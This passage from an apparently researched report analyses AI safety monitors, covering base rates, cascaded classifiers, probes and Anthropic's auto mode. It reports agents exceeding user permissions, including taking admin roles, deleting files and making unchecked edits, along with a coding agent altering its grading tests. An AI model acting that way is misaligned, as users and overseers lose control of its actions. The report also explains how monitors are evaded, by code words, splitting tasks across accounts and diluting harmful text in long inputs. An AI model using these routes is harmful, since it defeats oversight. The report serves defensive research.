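The evidence for rotating reviewers or giving them breaks is indirect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Breaks might reduce such lapses, but the study did not test whether they do. Becker and colleagues list enforced delays and live reports of unsearched areas among the measures that failed to eliminate the higher miss rate for rare targets.

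Incentives may matter more. Some security centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people in the laboratory detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, though a target's rarity influenced them more than the reward did.

The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed wanted alarms to include the reason they fired and facts about the organisation. In one centre, a team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. A reviewer of AI traffic would similarly need to know whether an account belongs to a security company or what the user had permitted. Providing this context is a plausible remedy for benign triggers, but the interviews show only that analysts want it, not that it makes them more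 accurate. There is some evidence that context helps a program doing similar work. According to Anthropic, auto mode's improvement on Apollo's synthetic attacks came mainly from extra information about the systems it was protecting.

More text does not always help, however. When Anthropic tested the same monitor with the agent's prose and the tools' output left in, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. The company attributes this to the longer transcript and the agent's framing. Summaries written by a language model could shorten the reading, but they may also repeat the agent's account of what it did or leave out the one command that mattered. None of these studies tested whether such summaries help human reviewers, so a developer who uses them should measure how often reviewers recognize planted cases with and without the summary, and keep the original commands in view.

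## How much do second-stage classifiers and combined evidence help?

Another program can check a flag before it reaches a reviewer, as the second stage of a cascade does. The first stage can be very crude. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that OpenAI's first stage only checks whether a conversation is about a high-risk topic such as biology.

Suppose the invented service, with 100 bad sessions among its 10 million a day, runs two classifiers in a row. The first flags 95% of bad sessions and 5% of innocent ones, so it passes on 95 bad sessions and about 500,000 innocent ones. The second is the monitor from the earlier example, which flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of innocent ones when it scores all the traffic. If it does equally well on the sessions passed to it, it flags about 86 bad sessions and 5,000 innocent ones. Together, the two classifiers have a false-positive rate of 0.05%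 and a precision of 1.7%. The second classifier alone raised 100,000 false flags and had a precision of 0.09%.

A flag from the first classifier multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 19 (95% divided by 5%), and a flag from the second multiplies them by 90. Two flags multiply them by 1,710 (19 × 90), but only if the classifiers' errors are independent. The second classifier must be no more likely to flag an innocent session that the first flagged than one the first cleared, and no more likely to miss a bad session that the first missed than one the first caught.

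The two stages' errors are unlikely to be independent, because many of the innocent sessions that reach the second stage probably look like misbehaviour to any classifier. If the second stage wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, 50,000 false flags remain and the combined ratio falls to 171. In the worst case for accuracy, the first stage wrongly flags every innocent session that the second would. All 100,000 of the second classifier's false flags then remain, and the cascade only saves computing. A developer can avoid guessing by testing the second stage on the sessions that the first flags, because ratios measured that way always multiply.

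The second stage cannot catch bad sessions that the first stage misses. Here, the first stage misses five a day, so even a perfect second classifier would leave the cascade's recall at 95%. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging at the first stage and accept many false flags. Even so, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get the weaker first classifier to score a prompt as very likely harmless never has to get past the stronger second one.

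### Auto mode's two passes

Anthropic tested auto mode's two passes on the 10,000 real tool calls and 52 overeager actions described earlier, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms on real tool calls | Missed overeager actions | Missed synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

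For overeager actions, the second pass raises the ratio of recall to false-positive rate from about 11 to about 208. It clears 95% of the first pass's false flags, but also about 11% of its true ones.

That is a large improvement, but if only 1 action in 100,000 were overeager, precision would rise from 0.01% to just 0.2%. Auto mode would block about 480 harmless actions for each overeager one it blocked. For half of the blocks to be right, about 1 in 200 of the actions it checks would have to be overeager. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, but this makes little difference to the conclusion, because a miss rate between 9% and 30% would put the ratio between about 175 and 228.

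The second pass clears only about 4% of the data-theft attempts that the first pass flags, compared with 11% of the overeager actions. Anthropic found that most misses happen when the classifier wrongly treats an action as authorized by the user. This may explain the difference, because users seldom say anything that sounds like permission to send passwords to a stranger.

The two passes are probably far from independent, since they use the same model and the same text and differ only in the final instruction. If their errors were independent, the second pass used alone would wrongly block about 4.7% of harmless actions, the same share as it blocks among the harmless actions the first pass flags. If it never blocked a harmless action that the first pass allowed, the figure would be 0.4%. The lower figure is more plausible, because a careful pass should rarely block what a deliberately overcautious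 one allows. If so, most of the gain in accuracy comes from letting the model reason, and the first pass mainly reduces how often it has to, since more than nine in ten harmless actions never reach the second pass.

### What a cascade costs to run

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage monitor as

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

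They count only harmless traffic, because harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total cost much. In an earlier cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built to stop questions about weapons, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula therefore gives a total of about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so a better second stage could not have saved much more.

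The finished system, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces the first classifier with a probe that takes almost no compute to run. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the probe's score still counts in the second stage.

The finished system needs about one-fortieth as much computing as a single large classifier that reads every exchange. The earlier cascade had already cut computing by a factor of 5.4, and the finished system needs about an eighth as much as that cascade. Part of the fortyfold saving comes from a newer, better-optimised second classifier, which would have cut computing threefold without any first stage. Anthropic estimates that the system needs roughly 1% as much computing as the model it guards, if that model is Claude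 Opus 4.

The whole system flagged 0.05% of live queries, so the second stage clears more than 99% of what the probe passes to it. In that test, the system ran in the background and blocked nothing. On 10 million exchanges a day, the probe would pass on 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000.

This flag rate gives only an upper limit on precision, which depends on the assumed base rate. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with weapons, the 10 million exchanges would include 100 attempts, so at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. For half of the refusals to be correct, at least 1 exchange in 4,000 would have to be a real attempt.

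The system also held up well against paid attackers, who found one serious way around it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.7 on average, so the difference is too small to show that the newer system is harder to beat.

### Two refusal rates for the older system

Anthropic says in its summary that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for what they call the last generation, and the fall from that rate is only about 32%.

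The higher number comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method. The researchers ran classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, and the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than with the model alone. That is a net increase of about 19 conversations, so chance could have changed the figure considerably. The 0.073% is the share of live queries refused by a later version of the same design, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Its developers had set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

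The two rates therefore differ in unit, traffic, thresholds and subjects covered. Subjects and thresholds can change the result greatly. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to attackers covered all four kinds of weapon and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same coverage had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built two other systems between the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%, and the finished system, which had a rate of 0.05%. These two had lower rates than the finished system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems guarded different models at different times, so the small gaps may reflect differences in traffic. Still, the final step of the project appears to have reduced computation without making refusals rarer, although comparing the finished system only with the older design would suggest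 that it did both.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attackers by each monitor's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three monitors had learned from the same kind of data. This is why they combined a probe with a classifier rather than combining two classifiers.

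The likely reason is that the probe and the classifiers use different inputs. Both classifiers are language models that process the text of the exchange, so wording that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other. The probe uses the guarded model's internal activations, which may contain signs of harm that a separate, smaller model does not detect from the text. When each combination could refuse at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe and the larger classifier together let through the fewest attacks. The two classifiers together let through more and took more compute to run.

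The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to report the result, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. They also measured the overlap on attacks, so it mostly concerns missed attacks rather than false alarms. An innocent question from a toxicologist might still raise both monitors' scores, and the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

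Low correlation is also a poor guide to which monitors to combine. Two monitors can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and only shared mistakes reduce the benefit of adding a second monitor. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that the average correlation between monitors barely predicted how much combining them helped. Weak monitors varied the most, and verdicts converged as monitors became good enough to deploy. Groups chosen for the independence of their errors did no better than the single best monitor. Other researchers have found groups that beat their individual members, so a developer has to test each combination with the monitors it will actually use.

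### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade for detecting cyber-attack requests to Gemini. Their probe has two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Flash therefore cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms or catch attacks that the probe confidently clears.

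The probe and Flash have different weaknesses, which gives a combination something to work with.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
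| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted average, including long prompts | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted average uses the weights described earlier, so false alarms on ordinary traffic dominate it. A cascade of the two had a lower average error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so a cautious reading is that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper. It is unclear what share of prompts the cascade sends to Flash at its lowest-error setting, because the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

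Kramár and colleagues also worked out how to choose the two thresholds under a cost limit. The developer starts with Flash judging every prompt, then reassigns prompts to the probe in steps. Each step takes prompts from either the least or the most suspicious end of the probe's scale, whichever adds less error per Flash call saved. The error may fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. The developer stops when the cost is within budget.

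Some budgets fall between two pairs of thresholds, and the developer could meet them exactly by choosing between the pairs at random for each prompt. That would be unwise for a misuse monitor, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until the more lenient pair came up.

A monitor as accurate as Flash would still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If Flash alone read all the traffic and 1 prompt in 100,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 0.3%, based on its error rates on ordinary prompts and short attacks. Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's errors only as a weighted average, so its precision cannot be calculated, but it is probably similar because the cascade's error rate is close to Flash's.

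### Would a third stage help?

The two-stage cascade on the invented service left about 86 true flags and 5,000 false ones a day. A third classifier that cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones would leave about 77 true flags and 250 false ones, raising precision to almost a quarter. But such a classifier would be hard to build, because the innocent sessions still in the queue are those that both earlier classifiers wrongly flagged. Each added stage also loses some of the real cases.

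A stage also learns to clear only the kinds of innocent traffic that its training examples or instructions cover. If thousands of programmers adopt a new security tool whose commands look like an attack, every stage may flag them on the same day. Conversely, the first stage may clear unfamiliar misbehaviour, and then the later stages can't catch it, however good they are.

### Reading more at once

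More evidence can also come from the traffic itself. The older Anthropic design used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got round it by telling the model to use code words, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked like cooking to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It refused about half as much live traffic as the pair but used 50% more compute.

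The probe in the finished system combines evidence on a much smaller scale, averaging its score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word does not cause a whole reply to be flagged. But if a probe averages over an entire long prompt, a short harmful passage may barely change the score.

### Several flags on one account

Evidence can also build up across an account's sessions. Suppose 100 of the service's 10 million accounts belong to people seeking help with a weapon, and each account has three sessions in a month. The monitor flags 90% of the bad accounts' sessions and 1% of everyone else's. If its errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds that an account is bad by 90. That probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 0.09% after one flag, 7.5% after two and 88% after three. About 73 bad accounts and only 10 innocent ones would have three flags.

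This high precision from a fairly poor monitor depends on innocent users being flagged at random. If 1 innocent account in 1,000 belongs to someone like a toxicologist, whose sessions the monitor flags half the time, the average false-positive rate can still be 1%. But about 1,250 of these 10,000 specialists would have three flags, along with 9 other innocent users and the same 73 bad accounts, so precision would be 5.5% instead of 88%.

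Combining flags is still worthwhile in this example, because its 5.5% precision is about 60 times that of a single flag. The remaining false alarms are also easier to deal with because they come from a fairly small group of people. A reviewer who clears a toxicologist's account once could spare that person many later flags.

A rule that counts flags without adjusting for the number of sessions would mainly pick out heavy users. An innocent account with 100 sessions has about an 8% chance of collecting three or more flags, even if the flags are random. Each unflagged session is evidence of innocence, but only weak evidence if attackers also use their accounts for ordinary work.

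A monitor can use signals other than flags. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for users who keep sending near-copies of a request that the model has already refused, or whose aims change abruptly within a session. Repeated rewording can be a sign that someone is testing for a jailbreak, but a student whose innocent question the monitor wrongly refused may also reword it. The rewording signal then partly repeats the flag's mistake, so multiplying the two ratios would exaggerate the evidence.

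### Misuse spread over many accounts

An attacker can avoid accumulating flags on one account by using several. If someone opens a new account for each of three bad sessions, each account gets at most one flag and looks no worse than the thousands of innocent accounts with a single flag.

Splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces weakens the evidence further. If the monitor flags 2% of the pieces and 1% of innocent requests, a flag only doubles the odds. If the odds start at 1 in 100,000, reaching even odds would take 17 flags, and the many unflagged pieces would lower the odds again.

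*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor designed for this problem. For each new request, it retrieves related evidence from other users and agent sessions, then assesses whether the request could be part of a larger harmful task. It detected misuse up to 31% sooner than well-tuned ordinary monitors and added little delay for most of the simulated users.

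Linking accounts recreates the base-rate problem on a larger scale, because ten million accounts make about 50 trillion possible pairs. A monitor that wrongly linked only one innocent pair in a billion would produce about 50,000 false links. Simulated users may also have fewer misleading similarities than real users. For example, a class of real security students might all ask about the same exercise in the same week.

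## Why do classifiers trained on known categories miss new misbehaviour?

Cascades and flag totals across accounts both depend on monitors' scores, and a monitor gives high scores to what its developer trained it to detect. Misbehaviour that the developer never described may score low at every stage of a cascade and on every account.

### How a category gets into a monitor

A category usually begins as a written policy or an incident. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' weapons classifier, for example, started from a written list. Auto mode's rules drew on a log of incidents inside Anthropic, and later also on attacks that outside testers devised. After Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic gave the monitor explicit rules on where an agent may send secrets and other sensitive data.

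Next, people or language models turn the description into examples, which tend to be narrower than the policy. A policy may forbid all help with breaking into networks, but the examples might all be short requests in English.

Training adjusts the classifier until it separates harmful examples from harmless ones, using any feature that tells them apart. If every example of a destructive command deletes files, the classifier may learn to recognise deletion rather than damage. An agent that overloads a shared server would then get a low score. A prompted language model doesn't need this training, but its developer still writes the rules with particular cases in mind and tests the wording on them.

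The developer sets the threshold by comparing scores on the listed examples with scores on innocent traffic, then measures recall on more cases from the same list. The test therefore leaves out any misbehaviour that the original description omitted.

Live traffic does not easily supply training examples of new misbehaviour, because reviewers confirm only cases that the monitor already flags. Other misbehaviour has to be discovered another way, such as through a complaint from a user whose data has disappeared.

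### Why a recall of 95% can really be 57%

Suppose 60% of misbehaviour cases are of kinds on the developer's list, and the monitor finds 95% of those cases and none of the others. Its overall recall is then 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%.

On the invented service, 60 of the 100 bad sessions a day would be of listed kinds and 40 of unlisted kinds. The monitor would find 57 and miss 43. A test built from the list would still give a recall of 95%, because it would contain none of the kinds that account for 40 of the 43 misses. A larger test from the same list would only measure the 95% more precisely. Even catching every session of the listed kinds would only raise the number found from 57 to 60.

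A monitor may also catch some unlisted misbehaviour because it resembles a listed kind. The general formula is

overall recall = listed share × recall on listed kinds + unlisted share × recall on unlisted kinds

The table gives overall recall for a monitor that scores 95% on its developer's test.

| Share of misbehaviour that is listed | Finds none of the rest | Finds 25% of the rest | Finds 50% of the rest |
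|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| 60% | 57% | 67% | 77% |
| 30% | 29% | 46% | 64% |

The developer doesn't know the row or the column. The row can also change over time, as users find new purposes for a model or a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, but the test result would stay at 95%. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results, including their own, are likely to overestimate safety because real attackers can be more inventive than the people who write benchmarks.

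Cases that people noticed themselves, such as some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set, are a somewhat better test because nobody had to define the category before finding them.

### Sommer and Paxson's closed world

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, described a similar limit in computer security. They asked why hardly any organisation relied on machine learning to find new attacks on its network, even though it had succeeded in many other fields.

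They answered that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to earlier examples than at finding things unlike them. An online shop can recommend products by comparing customers' purchases, and a spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail. But nobody has examples of an attack that has not happened. Many experimental detectors therefore learned only from normal traffic and treated everything else as suspicious, which is called anomaly detection. This assumes a closed world, in which the examples cover every kind of normal traffic. The assumption fails because real networks keep producing harmless traffic that no one has seen before, and the detectors raise false alarms about it.

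Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning may be better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding unknown attacks. They based this on reasoning and experience with working networks, not on an experiment.

They criticised detectors that learn what is normal. A classifier trained on listed misbehaviour instead treats anything unlike its harmful examples as innocent, so it can miss unfamiliar misbehaviour. This argument is weaker for a prompted language model, which learned from a wide range of text before it was given any rules. It may recognise that an action is destructive even if no rule mentions it.

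### A new form of an old harm, or a new harm

Misbehaviour can be unfamiliar to a classifier in two ways. The harm may belong to a known category but appear in a new form, such as a request for help with a cyber-attack in a much longer prompt than any training example. Or the harm may fall outside every known category. For example, a policy that lists only weapons and malware does not cover a coding agent that alters the tests used to grade its work.

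Whether misbehaviour is a new category or a new form of a known one depends partly on the policy's wording. If an agent overwrites a project's shared history, that is a new category under a rule against deleting files without permission, but a new form of a listed harm under a rule against irreversible damage. Broad rules therefore cover some new kinds of harm, though the monitor still has to recognise them.

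Nearly all the published evidence concerns new forms of known harms. Researchers have to name a harm to build a test for it, so a test can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to test the monitor on a known harm that was left out of its rules and training.

### Judging what was said or what the agent did

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues comes close to such a test. Some of its monitors used instructions from earlier research on decomposition attacks. These monitors check the conversation for user requests that add up to something harmful. The researchers also tested them on prompt injection, where the user is innocent. The table shows the AUC for monitors based on the same model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

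| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The combined intent of the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action, given the same conversation | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The agent's action, from quotes extracted first | 0.953 | 0.990 |

Asking about the action instead of the content lowered the monitor's score by only 0.008 on the attacks the earlier instructions were written for, and it made an almost useless monitor very good on the other attacks. The monitors in the top two rows used the same model and were given the same text, so neither a lack of ability nor missing evidence explains the gap.

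A larger model did not fix the problem either. With Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the content monitor's AUC on prompt injection stayed between 0.58 and 0.71. The action monitor reached 0.81 with the smallest model and 0.98 with the largest.

Content monitors score especially badly on this test because even its innocent sessions contain planted instructions. Few innocent sessions in live traffic do, so a content monitor would probably be better at separating innocent sessions from misbehaving ones there. But it would do so by detecting the planted text, and would still fail to distinguish agents that obeyed the text from agents that refused.

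The action monitor succeeded on both threats because both end with the agent doing something harmful. That is a reason to define categories by the effects of the harm rather than its source. But an action monitor might still miss a harmful action that looks routine, and the researchers knew about both threats when they designed the test. A fixed list of categories can also leave out a threat completely. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, two ready-made classifiers the researchers also tested, had no category for prompt injection.

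### Inputs longer than the training examples

The Gemini probes had trouble even with a known category of harm, cyber-attack requests. Kramár and colleagues trained them to detect these requests in short prompts and conversations of several turns, but existing probe designs failed to generalise to much longer inputs, which are common in real use because people paste in documents and code.

One cause is that averaging scores across a prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a probe gives each token in a harmful passage a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags the prompt if the average is above 0. With 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 500, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.94, so the probe misses it. Another design, which learns how much weight to give each token, flagged too many harmless long inputs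 instead.

The researchers improved the probe's performance on long inputs by changing how it combines its token scores. One new design uses the highest-scoring tokens, and another uses the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. Neither needed long training examples, which would have made training more than ten times as expensive for similar results. But the researchers could design for long inputs because they knew to expect them. They also found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as a good design, and that jailbreaks and conversations over several turns remained only partly solved.

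Whether an attack was missing from the training data did not reliably predict whether the probe would miss it. This finding uses the miss rates given earlier for the probe selected for further experiments.

| Attack | In the training data? | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Yes | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% |
| Attacks that a model had disguised | No | 42.5% |

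The probe did best on known jailbreaks, which it had never been trained on, and missed a quarter of the attacks of another kind that it had been trained on. The jailbreaks may have been easy to catch because the underlying requests were close to the training examples. Whatever the reason, a developer can't estimate recall on an unfamiliar kind of attack just by checking whether it was in the training data.

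### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's figure of 17% for overeager actions. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's general aim clear but left open exactly what to change, how widely, or how risky the change was. The prompts covered four kinds of routine maintenance, which Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files.

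The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart reports that Claude Opus judged each one, people checked its verdicts, and 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and missed the other 115, or 81% (95% interval about 74% to 87%).

Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not check. On the other 160, the paper reports that the classifier had a miss rate of 70.3% and a false-positive rate of 31.9%. The rest of the table can be calculated from these rates and the total counts.

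| | Classifier examined | Classifier did not examine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Out of scope, missed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| In scope, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| In scope, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

The classifier never examined 51 of the 115 missed actions (44%). Machine Heart counts all 93 unexamined actions as misses, but this can't be right, because adding them to the 64 that the classifier examined and missed would give 157, more than the total of 115.

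The classifier's errors on the actions it examined were a larger problem in this test than the 51 actions it never examined. No change to the threshold could have caught those 51. But if the classifier had examined them and missed the same share as it did of the others, auto mode would still have missed about 70% of the out-of-scope actions. If it had instead caught everything it did examine, auto mode would have missed 36%.

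The unchecked edits mattered most when agents were clearing out old files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of out-of-scope actions. The command-line tool the agents expected was sometimes unavailable, so they edited files instead. Nothing suggests they were trying to avoid the monitor. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later study of how coding agents get approval, describes the same exemption in a newer version of Claude Code.

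Anthropic's 17% and this study's 81% are compatible because Anthropic used actions from employees' real sessions, while Ji and colleagues chose requests that make the limits of permission hard to judge. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. It also dates from April 2026, before the changes Anthropic announced in August. The 142 out-of-scope actions come from only four kinds of task, so they vary less than a reader might expect from their number.

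This test covered a known kind of harm, since exceeding the user's permission was already one of auto mode's main categories. The result is evidence that recall on one set of cases may not carry over even to other cases in the same category. The classifier may have relied partly on how large an operation looked. Auto mode missed 94% of out-of-scope actions when the request concerned a single object, but 78% when it covered the widest group of objects.

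### Could fewer false alarms mean more missed novelty?

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow, partly to limit false alarms. Following this advice may make a monitor worse at catching unfamiliar misbehaviour, which is likely to match the monitor's description only in part and so get a middling score. Raising the threshold removes cases with middling scores before those with high scores.

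Suppose a classifier's scores for innocent sessions, listed misbehaviour and unfamiliar misbehaviour form three bell curves of equal width. On average, listed misbehaviour scores five standard deviations above innocent sessions, and unfamiliar misbehaviour scores two above.

| False-positive rate | Recall on listed kinds | Recall on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 4% |

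The higher threshold cuts false alarms a hundredfold. The monitor seems to lose about a tenth of its recall on the developer's test, but it loses almost nine-tenths on unfamiliar misbehaviour. If 60 of the invented service's 100 daily bad sessions fell into listed categories and 40 were unfamiliar, the monitor would find about 56 at the higher threshold, down from 75 at the lower one.

This could lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. The lower threshold adds about 99,000 false flags a day. A developer who counted only listed misbehaviour would expect it to add about six catches, at roughly 17,000 reviews each. At the earlier figure of $10 per review, each extra catch would cost about $170,000, more than the $100,000 loss it averts. The lower threshold would actually add 19 catches, at about 5,200 reviews or $52,000 each, which makes it worthwhile.

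Narrower rules can have the same effect. Suppose a monitor keeps blocking agents that delete temporary files, so the developer adds an exception for temporary files. The false alarms stop, but the monitor also stops flagging agents that delete another team's temporary files while they are in use. The developer wrote the exception for known innocent cases, and nobody checked it against harms that had not yet occurred.

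The argument assumes that unfamiliar misbehaviour scores between innocent traffic and listed misbehaviour. If it scored no higher than innocent traffic, the monitor would miss nearly all of it at either threshold. If it scored as high as listed misbehaviour, raising the threshold would affect both equally.

The Gemini results give the assumption some support. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, which reduced false alarms, the probe caught 9% fewer short attacks but 47% fewer disguised attacks, which were not in the training data. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the disguised attacks may have been harder to detect. They were also a new form of a listed harm rather than an unlisted harm.

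A better test would remove one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's rules and training examples. Researchers would then measure recall on that kind and on the remaining kinds at several thresholds, and again each time they narrowed the rules. They would have to repeat this with many kinds, because any one might resemble a kind still in the rules or examples. If recall fell by the same proportion on removed and remaining kinds, the argument would be wrong.

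Even if the argument is right, it applies only to false alarms removed by making the monitor stricter about what it flags. A developer can also reduce false alarms by giving the monitor better information, which may help it recognise both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

### What general models and broad rules can catch

General language models often detect unfamiliar forms of misuse better than specialised classifiers do. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two on BELLS, a benchmark covering 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. General models that were simply asked whether a user's question was harmful did much better overall than specialised monitors already on the market. Some of the specialised monitors recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed almost all harmful questions that were asked directly or that used an unfamiliar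 technique.

The comparison may be partly unfair, because a product built to detect jailbreaks isn't designed to flag a plainly worded question. The categories of harm were also well known, and general models are trained on a great deal of text about all of them. BELLS is therefore good evidence that general models can recognise known harms in new forms, but weak evidence about how well they recognise new kinds of harm.

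The Gemini study's results are more mixed. In the comparison given earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many disguised and multi-turn attacks as the probe, but it missed more of the known jailbreaks than the probe did. Flash also raised more false alarms on harmless security questions, so it may have caught some of the unfamiliar attacks only because it flagged anything about security more readily.

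Broadly worded rules let a general model apply its training to cases the rules don't list. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In one internal case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier identified the role as going far beyond the request. A developer could hardly list every such mismatch in advance, but a rule against exceeding the request covers them all. However, Anthropic selected this example and published no count of similar cases the classifier missed.

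In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research tested a monitor more systematically, using synthetic attacks that covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the monitor. Apollo then tested the monitor again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

On this held-out set, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had at first missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, it would now catch 60 of those but miss about 18 others, for a total of 78 misses. The published miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%, combines the held-out attacks with the shared ones, so the drop partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had been able to study.

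The improvement on the held-out set suggests that Anthropic did more than teach the monitor to recognise particular attacks. The extra information it gave the monitor, such as whether a code repository is public, can help with any attack that sends private code to the wrong place, including one nobody has described. But Anthropic wrote both sets of attacks, so they probably had a good deal in common. It did not report whether the strengthened monitor also raised more false alarms.

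Another test with unseen attacks gives much less evidence about the monitor. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times, all of them new to Anthropic. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, less than one success in 720 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so auto mode had very few left to catch.

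Broad rules also leave more to the monitor's judgement, which can produce both false alarms and misses. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked almost a third of the authorised actions it examined and missed most of the unauthorised ones. Instructing it to block more readily would catch more unauthorised actions on tasks like these, but it would also interrupt even more of the work users had asked for.

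## Can wider searches find misbehaviour that no category describes?

Misbehaviour that scores low on every known category stays in the unflagged traffic, where a developer has to search for it without a description. The developer can read sessions at random, pick out unusual ones, group similar ones, or ask a language model to report anything that looks wrong. All four methods turn up far more innocent material than misbehaviour.

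### Reading sessions at random

A random audit requires no assumptions about what misbehaviour looks like. If a share π of sessions is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions include at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

If misbehaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of about 300,000 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reading them at five minutes each would take 105 people about 30 working days. If the readers recognised only half of the cases, they would need to read about 600,000 sessions for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

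Finding a particular new kind of misbehaviour is harder. In the earlier example, 40 of the invented service's 100 bad sessions a day were of unlisted kinds. If those 40 were split evenly among 20 kinds, each kind would occur twice a day, or once in 5 million sessions.

| Behaviour | Rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of at least one case | Time at 1,000 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4 | 35 in 100,000 replies | 8,500 | 9 days |
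| All misbehaviour on the invented service | 1 in 100,000 sessions | 300,000 | 300 days |
| One unlisted kind on that service | 1 in 5 million sessions | 15 million | 41 years |

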